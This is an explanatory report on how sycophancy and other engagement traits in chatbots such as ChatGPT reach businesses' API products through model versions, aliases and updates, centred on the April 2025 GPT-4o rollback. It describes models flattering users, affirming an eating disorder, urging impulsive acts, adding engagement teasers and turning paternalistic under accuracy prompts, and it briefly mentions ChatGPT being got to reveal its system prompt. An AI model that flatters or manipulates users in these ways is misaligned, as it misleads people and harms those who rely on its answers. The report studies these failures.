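# How engagement traits spread from consumer chatbots to API products through model updates

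## Model versions, API names and engagement traits

An engagement trait is a habit of a language model that pleases users, or keeps them talking, without serving their task. Flattery is a familiar example. Another is undue validation, as when a user gives one side of a quarrel and the chatbot says the other person was wrong. Some chatbots also end a complete answer with a teaser, such as an offer to reveal the one mistake most people make next. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating the user beyond what the facts support, is the best-measured engagement trait, probably because a tester can put a false claim into a prompt and count how often the model agrees with it.

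These habits matter outside chatbots because AI companies also sell other businesses access to their models. OpenAI, for example, runs the chatbot ChatGPT and sells access to models through an API (application programming interface), which lets another company's software send text to a model and receive an answer. A bank's support assistant may run on the same model as ChatGPT, a closely related one or a very different one, and its users usually cannot tell which. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and returned to an earlier version (a rollback). For businesses that had built on the API, the episode raised the question of whether their own products had changed too, and whether they could have prevented that by staying on a fixed version of the model.

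People may enjoy some extra warmth in a chat app, but in a business product it often causes problems for someone else. If a customer wrongly insists that a shop charged him twice, a support bot that agrees has either conceded a refund the shop doesn't owe or started a dispute that an employee will have to finish. An automated reviewer that praises weak code lets the bug through, and if the praise is a score passed to another program, nobody reads it. Closing lines that tempt users to continue also cost money, because API customers pay by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word. At the $30 per million output tokens listed on OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* page, adding a 30-token teaser to each of a million answers costs $900, not counting any further answers to users who accept the offer.

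### How training puts a trait into the weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. Developers set the weights by training the model, first in a long phase that teaches it to predict text and then in post-training, which shapes how it answers. In post-training, developers give the model example responses to imitate. They also score responses the model produces and adjust the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. The score, called the reward signal, can come from paid raters, a second model that predicts what raters would prefer, an automatic check such as running code against its tests, or thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from people using a chat app.

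Suppose a user pastes a flawed business plan into ChatGPT. One possible reply points out the flaw, and another calls the plan bold. If users click thumbs-up more often on the flattering reply, a reward signal built from those clicks scores it higher, and training shifts the model's weights toward similar replies, even if nobody at the company wants flattery. The shift may also affect replies on other subjects. Any other product that runs the same weights inherits it, though how strongly it shows depends on the instructions and the task.

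### The serving layer

Customers reach a model's weights only through the serving layer, which is everything between the weights and the answer that the provider can change. It includes system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), routing (the choice of which model takes a request), filters, inference software, and default settings such as how much randomness goes into picking each word. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model name stay fixed, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change and occasionally cause small differences in behaviour. On Anthropic's account, a customer who notices a stable model acting differently should suspect the infrastructure first.

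OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records two examples. On 3 February, OpenAI rebuilt part of its inference software so that GPT-5.2 ran about 40% faster, with the weights unchanged. On 25 September, it fixed an image-encoding fault that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna understood pictures, and it advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The names gpt-6-sol and gpt-6-luna stayed the same. Neither change involved flattery, so they are evidence only that behaviour can shift under a constant name.

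Whether an engagement trait spreads from a chatbot to API products depends largely on whether it comes from the model's weights or from the chatbot's system prompt. An instruction such as "be warm and encouraging" in the system prompt affects only the chatbot, because API customers supply their own instructions. If the company instead rewards warmth in post-training, the trait becomes part of the weights and affects every product that uses them.

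Engagement traits in a consumer chatbot may reach the API later or not at all. A company can run the same weights in both products with a different serving layer around each, or post-train separate versions for conversation and for business tasks. OpenAI kept two API names for GPT-5.1. Its *GPT-5.1 Chat* page describes gpt-5.1-chat-latest as the version then running in ChatGPT, and recommends plain GPT-5.1 for most API work. The page does not explain how the training of the two differed, so the separate names are a reason to expect different behaviour but do not prove it.

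The app and the API can also differ for a time after an update. *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* (Willison, 2025) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and released the new version in the API as chatgpt-4o-latest, promising to bring the improvements to a dated model "in the coming weeks". For a while, API customers could get the new behaviour or the old one, depending on which model name their software called. Changes made for ChatGPT can also later appear in the API under a dated name that doesn't show where they came from.

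### Five ways to obtain a model

A business that wants a model has several routes to one, and they differ in who holds the switch.

| What the business uses | Example | Who decides when the version changes |
|---|---|---|
| Dated snapshot | gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | The business, until the provider withdraws the version |
| Family alias | gpt-4o | The provider |
| Chat alias | chat-latest | The provider, following ChatGPT |
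| Cloud platform deployment | GPT-4o on Microsoft Foundry | The business chooses an upgrade policy; Microsoft sets the default version and its date |
| Seat in a managed product | ChatGPT Enterprise | The provider; an administrator may control access to some models |

A dated snapshot is a model version with a date in its API name, whose weights the provider promises not to change. The provider eventually announces that it will withdraw the model (deprecation), then stops serving it on a set date (retirement, or "shutdown" in OpenAI's usage). A pinned deployment is a product that calls a dated snapshot or another fixed version. OpenAI strongly recommends pinning production applications and building tests that show how prompts behave when the version changes. A regression test is a fixed set of prompts that a team runs on the old and new versions to find what got worse.

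An alias is an API name that the provider can point at a new version without the customer changing anything. A product is an unpinned deployment if it calls an alias or runs on a platform set to upgrade automatically. Family aliases, such as gpt-4o, carry the name of a model line and don't always point to its latest version. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page shows gpt-4o resolving to the snapshot of 6 August 2024, although one from 20 November 2024 is available. But OpenAI says that in January 2026 it repointed gpt-realtime-mini, a voice model, to a snapshot from the previous month and told customers who needed the earlier version to use its dated name.

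Chat aliases follow the model in ChatGPT, so they are the most direct route from the consumer product into other companies' software. The first, chatgpt-4o-latest, appeared in August 2024. Willison called it "risky to build software against" because it tended to change without warning. OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o* page lists it at $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for ordinary GPT-4o. It also lacked function calling, which lets a model trigger actions in the customer's own software, and structured outputs, which keep answers in a format that a program can read. Many business products need one or the other, so those gaps probably kept the alias out of much serious use.

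The successor, chat-latest, removed that barrier. It supports both features, as OpenAI's *Chat Latest* page shows, and costs the same per token as GPT-5.5. The remaining obstacle is OpenAI's advice, which recommends other models for production and offers chat-latest for testing improvements to chat. The alias also changes often. OpenAI released or updated it six times between 5 May and 24 November 2026, and in that period the description of what it follows changed from the "Instant" model in ChatGPT to the latest model available to paying subscribers.

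On a cloud platform, the customer creates a deployment of a model and chooses an upgrade policy for it. Microsoft offers three policies for standard deployments on Foundry, its platform for hosted AI models: upgrade when a new default version becomes available, upgrade only when the current version expires, or never upgrade automatically. It gives at least two weeks' notice before changing the default. In Microsoft's example, an auto-updating GPT-4o deployment switches from the August 2024 version to the November 2024 version, a change that OpenAI's gpt-4o alias has not made. Two companies that both say they use GPT-4o can therefore be running different weights, so a business trying to trace a change in tone needs to know the deployment's version as well as the model's name.

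A ChatGPT Enterprise seat gives an employee the chatbot itself. When GPT-5.6 Sol began rolling out to eligible paid plans in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) noted that access in managed workspaces could depend on administrator settings. So administrators have some say over which models staff can use, but choosing among the available models gives them much less control than staying on a snapshot would. Since October 2026, OpenAI has described chat-latest as the latest model for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users. In terms of engagement traits, a company that buys seats is therefore closer to the consumer app than one that builds its own tool on a snapshot.

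### Naming rules at four providers

Developers often can't tell from an API name whether it refers to a fixed model version, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral follow different naming rules, and two of the four have changed theirs recently.

OpenAI, Google and Mistral all offer model names containing "latest", but OpenAI's chat aliases follow a consumer product, while Google's and Mistral's follow releases to developers. Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* lets mistral-medium-latest point only to models in General Availability, the stage at which the company considers them ready for production, and warns that aliases can expose customers to unannounced changes in behaviour and price. In Google's Gemini API, a "latest" name can point to a stable, preview or experimental release, and Google gives two weeks' notice by email before each switch. According to a copy of Google's release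 notes at Tech Dev Notes (2026), gemini-flash-latest moved to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, the day that model came out. Google Cloud, a separate platform, limits its auto-updated aliases to stable models. If a company uses the same post-training for its chatbot and its API models, consumer tuning could still reach developers through any of these names, but it would arrive with an ordinary model release and not because the name follows the chatbot.

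Anthropic also used to offer such names, for instance claude-3-7-sonnet-latest, as a convenience for development and testing. From the Claude 4.6 generation on, its model names carry no date, and Anthropic states that each refers to a single fixed snapshot, with any updated version released under a new name. On Anthropic's own API, claude-sonnet-4-6 is therefore a snapshot, while the older claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version. The two names have the same form, so a developer who assumes they work the same way will be wrong about one of them.

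Mistral's fixed names have a major and a minor number, as in mistral-medium-3-5, while mistral-medium-3 moves to the newest minor version. Models in Public Preview, the stage before General Availability, use the same two-number format, but Mistral may update them silently, so customers have to check a model's stage as well as its name. For production, Google recommends a stable name such as gemini-3.5-flash, which is also undated. Google says stable models "usually don't change", a weaker promise than Anthropic's.

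OpenAI's practice is the hardest to determine because it seems to have changed during 2026 without a stated rule. GPT-5.5 has a dated snapshot, gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, but the default snapshot on OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page is gpt-5.6-sol, with no date, and the only one on its *GPT-6 Astra* page is gpt-6-astra. The *GPT-6 Astra* page includes OpenAI's standard sentence that snapshots let customers "lock in a specific version of the model". This doesn't establish that gpt-6-astra is fixed, because the same sentence appears on the page for chat-latest, a name whose underlying model OpenAI says it will update regularly. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page also calls gpt-5.2-chat-latest a snapshot, although OpenAI had repointed that name in February 2026 to match ChatGPT. Most likely, gpt-6-astra is fixed, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra under its own name. But customers have to infer this from OpenAI's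 past behavior, whereas Anthropic tells its customers in writing that its versions are fixed.

### Four questions for the evidence

Whether a business can keep engagement traits out by pinning its model version depends first on whether consumer tuning reached the API name it calls. An update to ChatGPT that went only to a chat alias leaves every dated snapshot unchanged. The outcome also depends on whether the pinned version stays the same, since the provider can alter the serving layer around fixed weights, and on how long the business can keep that version before the provider retires it. Finally, it depends on whether the replacement carries the trait. A business that avoided every change to the consumer chatbot may still receive the accumulated tuning when it has to migrate.

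## The April 2025 GPT-4o update and which API names it reached

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. By Monday it had begun to withdraw that version because it flattered users. Two OpenAI posts, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explain fairly well how the model came to do this. Neither post mentions the API, so the evidence on what developers received is patchier and comes from release notes, news reports and forum posts.

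### From rollout to rollback

The rollout began on 24 April. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and published little about it. The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists better timing for saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and small changes that made the model more proactive in guiding conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the update had improved both intelligence and personality. He admitted that the model "glazes too much" (slang for flattering people), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman calls ChatGPT 'annoying'* (2025).

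Users soon posted examples. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a man who told ChatGPT that a vase reminded him of a Josef Sudek photograph. ChatGPT called him "an absolute bloodhound of beauty". Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT provided. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

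OpenAI watched early usage for two days and decided on Sunday 27 April that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which it spread over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Free users got the earlier version first, and Altman said on the 29th that paying users would have it later that day.

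ChatGPT users could not decline the update. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one participant suggested that the company tag significant updates as minor versions so that people could stay on a stable one. API customers could already do roughly this by calling a dated snapshot.

### What OpenAI changed in training

Between GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 and the April 2025 incident, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT. Each involved new post-training. Staff typically tested many small adjustments separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result.

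The April version combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI didn't explain what the primary signal measured. It also said that a user's saved memories sometimes made the flattery worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

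In its first post, OpenAI had given a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) support that explanation in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reporting that OpenAI's teams traced the fault to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. Their reporting was part of a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The two explanations are compatible, since giving a new signal a large weight reduces the influence of the old one. But OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with a model retrained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from that signal.

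### How a reward built from clicks can favour agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the conditions under which reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases a model's agreement with false beliefs. In RLHF, a reward signal learned from people's preferences guides post-training. The paper starts with a model that can give several replies to the same prompt, some endorsing the user's mistake and some correcting it. Training makes each reply more or less likely according to its reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

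Suppose that every agreeing reply earns reward *a*, every correcting reply earns *c*, and the original model agrees with probability *p*. In this simple case their formula gives:

new probability of agreeing = *p*·e^(β*a*) / [*p*·e^(β*a*) + (1 − *p*)·e^(β*c*)]

β is how hard training pushes toward high rewards. Training makes the model agree more often if *a* is larger than *c*, and less often if *c* is larger.

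A hypothetical example shows how reweighting the signals can reverse the effect of training. Suppose the original model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time and β is 1. The primary signal scores corrections one point higher than agreement, while the thumbs signal scores agreement 1.5 points higher than corrections. With 90% of the weight on the primary signal, corrections score 0.75 points higher, and training reduces agreement to about 11%. With the weight split evenly, agreement scores 0.25 points higher, and training raises it to about 24%. If β is 4 instead, the same 0.25-point lead raises agreement to about 40%.

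Shapira and colleagues show that under strong training pressure, a few replies that agree with a user's mistake and earn extremely high scores can dominate, even if corrections score better on average. The effect is small where the original model almost never agrees with the mistake, because training has few agreeing replies to amplify. Models will therefore probably drift more on questions they already answered inconsistently, such as whether a business plan is good, than on facts they reliably got right.

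They trace the bias to the preference data. If raters favour replies that affirm their views, the learned reward scores those replies higher. Such reward gaps were common in their computational experiments and caused behaviour to drift in every configuration they tried. These results make OpenAI's explanation plausible but don't confirm it for GPT-4o, because OpenAI hasn't released that model's reward data.

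Meta ran an experiment closer to OpenAI's situation, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether users would leave a "Love" reaction on a reply from the Meta AI chatbot, which only about 0.1% of messages receive. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to that prediction, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights for helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3.

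In live tests with at least a million prompts per version, the lower weight raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7% and the higher one by 28%. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. When Han and colleagues optimized too strongly for the reward, the model began adding repetitive closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to collect reactions.

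This is better causal evidence than OpenAI's account because the versions differed in a single weight. It shows that training on users' reactions can produce an engagement trait. But the team didn't measure how often the models agreed with false claims, so the evidence doesn't show how much the reward increased sycophancy in the strict sense.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) also traces part of the problem to post-training. Across five model families, it finds that models already treat a claim in the prompt as evidence before post-training. Post-training makes them firmer about their answers in general, but it also adds a tendency to give up a stated answer when the user objects. How often a model gives way is unrelated to how firmly it holds the answer.

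### Why OpenAI's tests missed it

Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the April model, which scored it on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions and usage with everyone else's. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. No launch test tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

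Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talked to the model at length, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also objected to the candidate known internally as HH. The team thought it was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, and set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. But HH had done best in A/B tests, where users preferred its replies and were more likely to return each day. OpenAI launched it because of those results and later called this the wrong decision.

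The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the kind of feedback OpenAI had just added to the reward. If users click thumbs-up for flattery, a model trained on their clicks will flatter more and also do better in the test. Meta's results show how closely reward scores can match live test results. Across ten earlier model versions, the reward model's scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in Love reactions during live tests. Han and colleagues therefore favored using the score in release decisions, but only together with separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety.

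After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

### The March update and the missing dated model

OpenAI's release notes show that the GPT-4o update of 27 March, a month before the incident, reached developers through chatgpt-4o-latest on the day it appeared in ChatGPT. OpenAI promised to follow it with a dated model, which seems never to have appeared. A reply in the forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality* referred to a coming "gpt-4o-2025-XX" that would carry over some of what people saw in ChatGPT. In another thread, *New Update to ( gpt-4o-2025-03-26 ) is not available on dashboard?*, a developer asked why the new version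 was missing and was told that it had probably never become a dated model and had existed only in chatgpt-4o-latest. OpenAI's release notes list no such model through May 2026. Those notes mainly cover ChatGPT, so the missing entry isn't proof, but it is consistent with plain gpt-4o still resolving to the August 2024 snapshot.

OpenAI hasn't explained what happened to the plan. The person who answered the developer guessed that the sycophancy problem had affected the March version too. GPT-4.1 may also have made a new dated GPT-4o seem unnecessary, though this is another guess. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers in April, and The Decoder described it as a steadier option than the alias.

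Whatever the reason, developers who wanted GPT-4o as it behaved in ChatGPT after 27 March could get it only through the alias.

### Did the April update reach the alias?

The two news reports on whether the 25 April update reached the API conflict. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), published on the day of the release, says the new version was "not yet accessible to developers via the API". A day later, The Decoder wrote that the API alias chatgpt-4o-latest still pointed to the most recent ChatGPT model. If both were right, OpenAI must have updated the alias in between. But The Decoder may have been describing only the alias's intended use, and neither outlet reported sending prompts to it.

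OpenAI's release notes slightly support Neowin's account. The March entry names the alias, while the April entry doesn't mention the API, and both of OpenAI's posts about the incident describe the update as one to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. But the alias was meant to follow ChatGPT, and OpenAI could have updated it over the weekend and restored it on Monday without publishing anything.

No known OpenAI statement or dated test establishes whether the update reached chatgpt-4o-latest. A good test would compare the alias's answers to the same prompts before 24 April, during the weekend that followed and after the rollback. OpenAI has since retired the alias, so nobody can run that test now, but a company that saved its API traffic from those days might still have the evidence.

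Users on OpenAI's forum have argued that developers never received the flattering model because ChatGPT and the API run different versions of GPT-4o. This is well supported for dated snapshots. The newest one, gpt-4o-2024-11-20, was five months old at the time of the April update, and plain gpt-4o pointed to an even older one. The claim is less certain for chatgpt-4o-latest, because that alias existed to give developers the version used in ChatGPT.

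| API name | Update of 27 March 2025 | Update of 25 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 and older dated snapshots | Not included | Not included |
| gpt-4o | Not included | Not included |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | Included from 27 March | Unresolved |
| A dated GPT-4o from 2025 | Promised, apparently never released | None known |

The claim is even weaker if "the flattering model" includes the March version. During the incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic and annoying, in a post that Willison quoted. OpenAI's release notes show no other GPT-4o update between 27 March and 25 April, so he was almost certainly including the March one, which did go into the alias. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also count it among the sycophantic versions. On that evidence, some developers were already calling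 a model that Altman considered too flattering, regardless of what happened to the alias in late April. His remark doesn't establish how much flattery those developers' users saw.

### Which version OpenAI restored

OpenAI said only that it had gone back to the previous version of GPT-4o. The Times reported that this was the late-March model, known internally as GG, which the company kept because it didn't want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. DeepLearning.AI instead identified the restored model as gpt-4o-2024-11-20.

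The Times account is more likely to be right. Its reporters had sources inside OpenAI. The company had also updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT in January and March, so the March model immediately preceded the April one. DeepLearning.AI's article also calls the withdrawn update gpt-4o-2025-04-25. That looks like the name of a dated snapshot, but there is no sign that OpenAI ever offered it to developers.

It seems likely that OpenAI restored the March version, which was available in the API only as chatgpt-4o-latest. In that case, the rollback would have removed the worst of the flattery from ChatGPT but left a version that Altman had also criticised, and developers using the alias would have been using that version too. If OpenAI restored the November snapshot instead, developers could have chosen the same model by its dated name and kept using it.

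### What the two fixes could do for developers

OpenAI's Sunday night fix changed the wording of ChatGPT's system prompt. Willison (2025) published a comparison of the old and new prompts, which someone had got ChatGPT to reveal. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, at first suggested that the original prompt had caused the problem. OpenAI later said it hadn't, and that the new wording was a temporary measure during the rollback.

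API customers write their own system prompts, so this fix didn't reach them. If the alias pointed to the April weights that weekend, a customer using it would have kept getting flattery until OpenAI moved the alias back. The customer could have copied OpenAI's new instruction into its own prompt. But Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder, pointed out at the time that a prompt can't simply switch off sycophancy that came from training.

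A prompt can still reduce sycophancy a good deal. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models in 390 scenarios built to reveal sycophancy over several turns. With a baseline prompt, the failure rate ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and a prompt that told the models to prioritise accuracy lowered it for all eight. But in 110 other scenarios, where the user deserved some validation, the same prompt caused more failures by making the models paternalistic. About half of those new failures were severe. Overcorrection might matter little to a firm that reviews code but could be a serious fault in a health service.

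A developer who tries such a prompt also needs to test it over a whole conversation. In *FIGS*, 94% of the sycophancy failures came after the first reply, so single-question tests would miss most of them.

Unlike the prompt change, the rollback replaced the weights, so it would have fixed the problem for anyone calling a name that pointed to the April version, whatever their system prompt contained. But OpenAI controlled the timing and chose the replacement. A customer on the alias who wanted to avoid both recent versions could have switched to gpt-4o-2024-11-20, but they would have lost the other improvements from March and had to recheck their prompts on the older model.

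### How far one incident can be generalised

The March update shows that a change to ChatGPT's model could reach outside developers on the same day. Consumer feedback can also help make a model so flattering that people notice within days, even after it has passed the company's own tests, as the April update shows. Two updates are too few to establish how often this happens, and nobody appears to have measured flattery in ChatGPT and the API side by side that April. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares ChatGPT with an API alias, but at a later date, so its results can't replace an April comparison.

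The incident also didn't test whether habits that began in ChatGPT can spread more slowly, by entering a new dated snapshot and reaching businesses when they upgrade. Customers who had pinned their model in April 2025 avoided the update because their snapshots were older than it. OpenAI's two posts don't suggest that it held the update back to protect them. In March, OpenAI had planned to release ChatGPT's latest improvements as a dated snapshot. If it had, developers who moved to that snapshot could have locked in the personality that Altman called annoying a month later.

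## Later ChatGPT updates that reached the API, 2025 to 2026

After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes to its models. Its notes are now detailed enough for outsiders to compare when changes reached ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) cover the app, a second page covers model updates, and the API changelog covers the model names that developers can call. Between February and November 2026, OpenAI logged nine launches or moves of a chat alias, eight of which fell on the same day as a change to the model in ChatGPT.

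These dates need some care because OpenAI decides what to announce and its notes contain no measurements of behaviour. When OpenAI writes that an update "reduces" a habit, readers can't tell by how much.

The notes also have gaps. The changelog has no entry for 27 March 2025, although OpenAI updated chatgpt-4o-latest that day, and it never recorded the launch of gpt-5-chat-latest. A missing entry from 2025 is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. OpenAI described a June 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant only in the ChatGPT app's notes, and an October update that made GPT-6 less flattering only in its model notes, so a company that followed just one of the two pages would have missed one of these updates.

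Most of the ChatGPT column below comes from OpenAI's own notes. The 5 May entry relies on Codersera's *OpenAI May 2026* (2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, and the 29 October entry relies on Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects OpenAI's announcements. "Instant" is OpenAI's name for the fast models that handle everyday questions in ChatGPT.

| Date | Change in ChatGPT | Chat alias in the API changelog |
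|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant: better responses to people in distress | No entry |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant: more conversational personality, through the system prompt | No entry |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant: more measured tone | gpt-5.2-chat-latest moves |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant launches | gpt-5.3-chat-latest launches |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant: fewer teasers | gpt-5.3-chat-latest moves |
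| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant becomes the default | chat-latest launches |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant: more readable, fewer long or bulleted answers | chat-latest moves |
| 24 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant: better advice, more responsive to objections | chat-latest moves |
| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol: more reliable facts, more focused answers | chat-latest moves |
| 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol arrives for paying subscribers | chat-latest moves |
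| 29 October 2026 | GPT-6: less flattery, mainly for Free and Go users | No entry |
| 24 November 2026 | No matching announcement found | chat-latest moves |

### Thirteen days of teasers

The teaser-style closing line is the clearest example of an engagement trait in this record. On 3 March 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3 Instant in ChatGPT and released gpt-5.3-chat-latest in the API. According to the changelog, this alias pointed to the version of GPT-5.3 Instant then used in ChatGPT.

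On 16 March, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to improve its follow-up tone and reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". According to the API changelog, OpenAI pointed gpt-5.3-chat-latest to the latest model in ChatGPT the same day.

Customers who called the alias probably had the teasers for 13 days and then received the fix without doing anything. OpenAI hasn't said this; it is inferred, and it depends on the teasers having come from the weights. If an instruction in ChatGPT's system prompt had caused them, API customers would never have had them, since they write their own instructions. But OpenAI could then have fixed the problem by editing the prompt, without moving the alias. The weights are therefore the likelier source, although OpenAI may have had another reason to move the alias that day.

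The 13 days apply to this alias only. Earlier models may also have used teasers, and OpenAI claimed only to have reduced them. The number a business's users saw would also have depended on the product. An open-ended tutoring app has much more room for teasers than a support bot instructed to answer in two sentences. A company that kept its logs from that month could count the closing teasers before and after the 16th.

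OpenAI wrote on 3 March that GPT-5.3 Instant directly reflected user feedback about tone and conversational flow, and that it produced fewer "unnecessary dead ends". A model that learns to avoid dead ends might learn to end every answer with a hook, which could explain why GPT-5.3 Instant had this habit at launch. OpenAI hasn't made that connection, though, and "dead ends" may just mean refusals.

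### Weights that travel and settings that stay in the app

The 10 February update is the best documented. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 Instant would be "more measured and grounded in tone" in both ChatGPT and the API, and updated gpt-5.2-chat-latest the same day. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, also lists a version of the chat model with that date.

The changelog entry for the API update mentions only the chat alias. In May, Microsoft still listed a single version of plain GPT-5.2, dated December 2025, so businesses that called that model probably saw no change in tone.

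Nineteen days earlier, on 22 January, OpenAI had changed the same model's personality through ChatGPT's system prompt. The change, announced as a "Personality System Prompt Update", made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and better at adapting its tone to the context. ChatGPT users might have noticed two similar changes in tone within three weeks, but only the later one could directly reach API customers' products, because the January update was a prompt change. OpenAI could still have trained a later model to imitate the January personality, but there is no evidence that it did.

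For its update of 3 October 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant, with guidance from mental health experts, to recognise signs of distress, calm the conversation and point people to crisis services. It also changed ChatGPT's routing to send sensitive parts of some conversations to this model. OpenAI could offer the retrained model through the API, but the routing was part of ChatGPT.

OpenAI's changelog has no entry for that update, but Microsoft provides better evidence that the updated weights reached the API. Microsoft lists a version of gpt-5-chat dated 3 October 2025, which it describes as a significant enhancement in emotional intelligence and mental health. The version date doesn't show when Azure customers could first use it.

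OpenAI presented the distress update as a safety measure, so it should not count as an engagement trait. It is relevant here because a change made for people confiding in ChatGPT also became part of a business product. Microsoft told its customers to expect more "nuanced and empathetic interactions". A clinic might welcome that, but a company that had carefully set the tone of a debt-collection assistant would need to retest the assistant.

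The 28 May update to GPT-5.5 Instant was also mostly harmless in this respect. OpenAI announced it for both ChatGPT and the API, and promised answers that were easier to read and relied less on bullet points. Many businesses would prefer such answers, unless their software relies on lists. By contrast, when OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 Instant Mini in July as the model ChatGPT falls back on when users reach their limits, it said the API would not change.

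### One alias across generations

Until May 2026, each GPT-5 chat alias was limited to one generation of models. OpenAI could move gpt-5.2-chat-latest to a newer version of GPT-5.2 Instant, as it did in February, but a customer who wanted GPT-5.3 Instant had to change the model name in its software, which was a natural time to run tests.

On 5 May, OpenAI released chat-latest, an alias with no model generation in its name. OpenAI also began shutting down the older aliases. *Deprecation notice*, a forum post that reproduces an email from OpenAI, gives 23 July as the shutdown date for gpt-5-chat-latest and gpt-5.1-chat-latest.

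OpenAI has since updated chat-latest five times, on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November, or about every six weeks. The alias started on GPT-5.5 Instant. In August it switched to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model for Plus and Pro subscribers, and in October to GPT-6 Sol, the model for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users. Customers using the alias therefore went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 in five months without changing their code. OpenAI didn't name the model behind the November update. It may have been GPT-6.2 Sol, which had come out in the API a week earlier, but this is a guess.

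OpenAI has also changed the model it recommends for production instead. It recommended GPT-5.5 in May and June, GPT-5.6 Sol in August, the GPT-6 family in October and the GPT-6.2 family in November.

A new model generation can change more than tone. Microsoft warns customers who upgrade from gpt-5-chat to gpt-5.1-chat that the newer model reasons before it answers and no longer accepts the temperature setting, which controls randomness. Azure customers encounter this change when they switch model names, but chat-latest keeps the same name when its model changes, so a comparable change could reach its users overnight. OpenAI has at different times listed the context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) for chat-latest as 128,000 tokens and as 400,000 tokens.

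Customers who dislike an update to chat-latest can't return to the previous version, because OpenAI's page for the alias lists only chat-latest itself. OpenAI's changelog entries for chat aliases also list no dated version to fall back on, unlike the January entry for gpt-realtime-mini.

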